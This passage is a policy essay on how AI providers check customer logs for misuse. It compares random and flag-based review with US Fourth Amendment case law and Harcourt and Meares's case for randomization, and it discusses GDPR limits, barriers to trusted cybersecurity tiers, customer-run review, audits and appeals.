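On a five-point scale, Arab passengers' trust was 0.61 points lower on average. Hasisi and Weisburd used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The gap shrank to 0.24 points when the regression included passengers' backgrounds, whether the check made them feel safer, and whether they felt singled out, humiliated or intimidated. When it also included whether their suitcases were opened, the gap was 0.12 points and no longer statistically significant.

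Researchers who surveyed passengers concluded that the way staff treated Arab passengers explains most of the difference in trust between them and other passengers. Ethnicity still mattered, since staff were far more likely to open Arab passengers' suitcases in the first place. Some passengers may also have felt humiliated because they already distrusted the inspectors. The survey can't separate these explanations.

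A later survey of 1,970 passengers at the same airport supports the main conclusion. *Is it the what or the how* found that fair behaviour by staff reduced the effect of four extra security measures on how hostile the checks seemed, although two of the measures still had an effect of their own. *Closing the Gap* found that Israeli Muslims were less willing than other passengers to cooperate with security, but more willing than other passengers who had similar views of its fairness and legitimacy.

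Hasisi and Weisburd recommend making searches less visible to other passengers. Log review already avoids public embarrassment because nobody sees it happen. But customers who can't see the checks can't tell whether the provider applies them evenly, so the provider has to offer some other proof that it does.

### Discretion, chance and the courts

American courts have considered for decades when the police may stop people they don't suspect of anything. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court reviewed a case in which a patrolman stopped a car without seeing any violation and found marijuana. He had followed no guidelines in deciding to stop the car.

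The Court ruled that officers can't use "unbridled discretion" to stop drivers and check their papers. It suggested that the police could lawfully question all oncoming traffic at a roadblock. The patrolman had chosen the car himself, though lawyers called the stop "random". A random check by an AI provider is closer to the roadblock, because software makes the selection.

The Court also doubted that spot checks achieved much. It reasoned that officers would find more unlicensed drivers among people who commit traffic violations than among drivers stopped at random. In the running example, reviewing flags has the same advantage over random checks.

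In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court approved checkpoints for drunk drivers. The police chose the locations under guidelines and stopped every vehicle, so officers had no choice about whom to stop. But neutral selection isn't always enough. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the police stopped a fixed number of cars at roadblocks and walked a drug-sniffing dog around each. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, but the Court ruled against the city because the roadblocks' main purpose was ordinary crime control, not road safety or policing the border. The decision did not affect airport searches.

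In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, Harcourt and Meares (2011) defend random selection more strongly. They argue that police suspicion usually attaches to a group, such as people who run from officers or have a bulge in a pocket, and that officers then choose whom to stop within it. As evidence that these choices can be biased, they cite a study of Los Angeles police by Ian Ayres, in which searches of Black people were 37% less likely to uncover a weapon than searches of white people. A random draw may select a particular person without good reason, but it prevents officers from choosing that person out of bias.

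Harcourt and Meares don't support searching people without any suspicion, however. They want courts to set a minimum probability of finding an offence, and the police to choose people at random only within groups that meet it. If a programme turned out to miss that minimum, the police would compensate the innocent people they had searched. The table compares success rates that Harcourt and Meares report with the share of misusers among accounts in the running example.

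| Who is checked | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|
| Drivers at the Indianapolis roadblocks | 9% (4.7% for drugs) |
| Drivers at the Michigan sobriety checkpoints | 1.6% |
| Vehicles at border patrol checkpoints the Court approved in 1976 | 0.12% |
| Flagged unvetted accounts | 14% |
| Flagged vetted accounts | 1.8% |
| Unvetted accounts picked at random | 0.18% |
| Vetted accounts picked at random | 0.02% |

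The Court rejected the most successful of the three police programmes and approved the other two, so it didn't decide on success alone. Harcourt and Meares's argument clearly supports checking a random sample of flagged accounts when reviewers can't read them all. It gives much weaker support to sampling from every account, especially vetted ones. A provider would have to justify those checks by their value for deterrence and measurement.

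To the many readers who will feel that the police should leave innocent people alone, Harcourt and Meares reply that the police already don't do this for young men in poor neighbourhoods. New York police stopped 531,159 people in 2008, and about 90% of the stops led to no arrest or summons. Random selection would spread the burden of being checked more evenly, both in policing and on an AI service, where honest security testers set off the filters far more often than other customers.

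### What binds a private company

The Fourth Amendment limits governments, so a private AI provider can search its customers' logs without meeting the Court's standards. These cases are useful to the provider only as a guide to what people are likely to consider fair.

Data-protection law does bind private companies. The main European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people, which many prompts contain. A company needs a legal basis for using this information, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. It must tell people what it collects and why, and it may not keep more than it needs or keep it longer than it needs to. With some exceptions, people also have a right not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

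The GDPR doesn't forbid random checks or require exemptions. But checking a small random sample, with software reading it first, would be easier for a provider to defend than routine reading by staff. The provider would also have to tell users about these checks in advance.

### Who can't get into a trusted tier

Exemptions are hardest to justify to honest people who can't get one. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit individuals to their lowest tier of cybersecurity access. A freelance tester with ten years' experience therefore can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, while a new employee at an accredited firm can use it as soon as an administrator adds them.

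The route for small firms requires two certified testers, so a one-person company would need other evidence. An in-house team must prove that its organisation has a security programme, with either the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognised security certificate, or a scheme that has run for at least 12 months and pays outsiders who report flaws. A young company or a charity may have none of these, even if its testers are excellent.

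A firm's location also matters. Two of the accreditations Anthropic gives as examples, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes. Testing firms elsewhere can use international evidence instead, such as membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so certificates can't help honest firms there.

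Some of these differences are reasonable. A firm usually has more to lose than an individual, which makes it easier to deter, and its colleagues may notice misuse. But a requirement is hard to defend if it mainly measures how much paperwork an applicant can handle. A provider could offer applicants who can't meet such a requirement access in return for more checks. In the basic inspection game, deterring a firm with a gain of 5 and a loss of 20 took a 40% check rate. An individual with the same gain and a loss of 10 would need a rate of 67%. Human reviewers could not check a large tier at that rate, but they could perhaps do so for a few dozen independent researchers who agreed to it.

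Applicants also need to know what is expected of them. In 2026, companies were competing to join a White House "trusted partner" programme that gives them access to the most advanced AI models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the programme outside the administration. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reports that many details of a new government process for advanced AI were confidential.

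When criteria are unpublished, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed on security, lacked the right contacts or was rejected by mistake, so it doesn't know what to improve. A government may have good reasons to hide intelligence about a particular applicant, but it can still publish the standard that applicants have to meet. Anthropic's detailed list of evidence is much better in this respect, even if some of its requirements are too demanding.

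### Confidentiality and linked logs

Businesses that object to log retention often owe confidentiality to somebody else. A law firm's client or a hospital's patient never agreed to let an AI company's staff read about them, and the business can't always agree on their behalf. People harmed by misuse, such as the victims of a break-in, never agreed to that risk either. The dispute is therefore partly between two groups who aren't party to the provider's contract with its customer, so the provider can't settle it simply by pointing to that contract.

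Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that regulated businesses couldn't adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violated privacy rules, including the GDPR. That seems too broad, because the GDPR protects information about people, not trade secrets as such, and it lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract. But professional secrecy, banking rules and a firm's promises to its own clients can be stricter, so businesses often have a sound objection to storage even where the GDPR isn't the reason.

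The amount of exposed material is also growing. Willing points out that an AI agent working across a company's software may handle far more information than a chatbot that answers one question. A reviewer who opens a month of an agent's logs could find customer records, internal messages and source code unrelated to the flag.

Anthropic also has a strong argument, since a provider that can't link sessions will miss some of the most serious misuse. In the best compromise so far, software links sessions on storage that the customer controls, and people read the text only when something looks wrong. Customers should still ask what "zero retention" covers. Willing says a provider may handle metadata, safety signals and other details separately from prompts and answers, and advises customers to ask who holds the encryption keys.

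These arrangements also favour large organisations. A lawyer who works alone owes clients the same confidentiality as a big firm, but the new systems are for eligible or approved businesses. A provider that grants confidentiality because of a professional duty should offer it to anyone who can prove they have that duty.

### When customers investigate themselves

When customers handle their own flags, as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards allows, the reviewer works for the organisation under review.

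It matters little that the reviewer works at the same firm as the user if a thief has stolen the account, but a rogue employee may be the reviewer's manager or, in a small firm, the reviewer. The firm's security team should therefore send flags to someone who doesn't use the exempted access and doesn't report to anyone who does.

Even an honest firm may prefer to hide misuse it finds. Suppose the firm would lose 2 units of value by reporting misuse, through extra scrutiny and lost access, and 20 units if it hid the misuse and the provider found out. The firm does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the provider promised to treat prompt reports leniently, so that the firm lost only 0.5 units by reporting, that threshold would fall to 2.5%. Leniency should cover a firm that catches one bad employee, but not a firm that keeps reporting the same problem.

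The provider can raise the chance of discovery by sending staged alerts and seeing how the customer responds. A customer that ignores half its alerts has less than a one in 1,000 chance of handling ten staged ones properly. This tests for carelessness but not dishonesty, because a front company knows which alerts come from its own misuse and could easily handle the rest properly.

Customer-run review is therefore not independent enough when the customer itself is suspected of misuse. In that case the provider needs some information of its own, as OpenAI gets from Private Safety Processing, and the right to suspend access if the customer's explanation is unconvincing. To protect confidential material, the provider and customer could agree in advance on an outside reviewer, such as a law firm, that would read the flagged text and report only whether it showed misuse.

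### Making the checks easier to accept

Publishing the rules would help justify either approach. A provider should say what earns an exemption, which checks it removes, and the minimum rate at which random checks continue. It can do this without revealing which sessions it will check. It should also state a narrow purpose for the checks, as the Indianapolis case suggests, because users who accept random checks for serious misuse haven't agreed to let the sales department study their work.

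People also need to know who has read their logs. Anthropic already records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, but this record protects customers only if someone outside the review team inspects it. Harcourt and Meares propose that police give everyone they search a card explaining the programme. An AI provider should be more careful about individual notices, because an attacker who received one and then faced no action would learn that his misuse had passed review. Publishing yearly totals of reviews for each tier would be safer.

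Users should be able to appeal both bans and rejected applications. Anthropic reversed about one in nine of the bans that users appealed, so its first decisions are not reliable enough to be final. Rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme can reapply, which helps someone with new evidence but not someone who thinks Anthropic misjudged the old evidence. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear appeals against bans, rejections and withdrawals of access, and the provider should give a reason specific enough for the user to respond to.

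An outside auditor should check the random draw. Before each draw, the provider could give the auditor a sealed, numbered list of accounts, then use a number that neither of them controls, such as a public lottery result, to decide which accounts to review. The auditor could repeat the calculation and compare the result with the reviews that staff completed. Users couldn't predict the selection because they wouldn't know their numbers on the list.

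The auditor should also look at who gets checked in practice. Harcourt and Meares warn that police who choose people at random can still end up profiling by race if the selection depends on something correlated with race, such as location. A provider that sampled only sessions during Californian office hours would check users in some countries much more than others without intending to.
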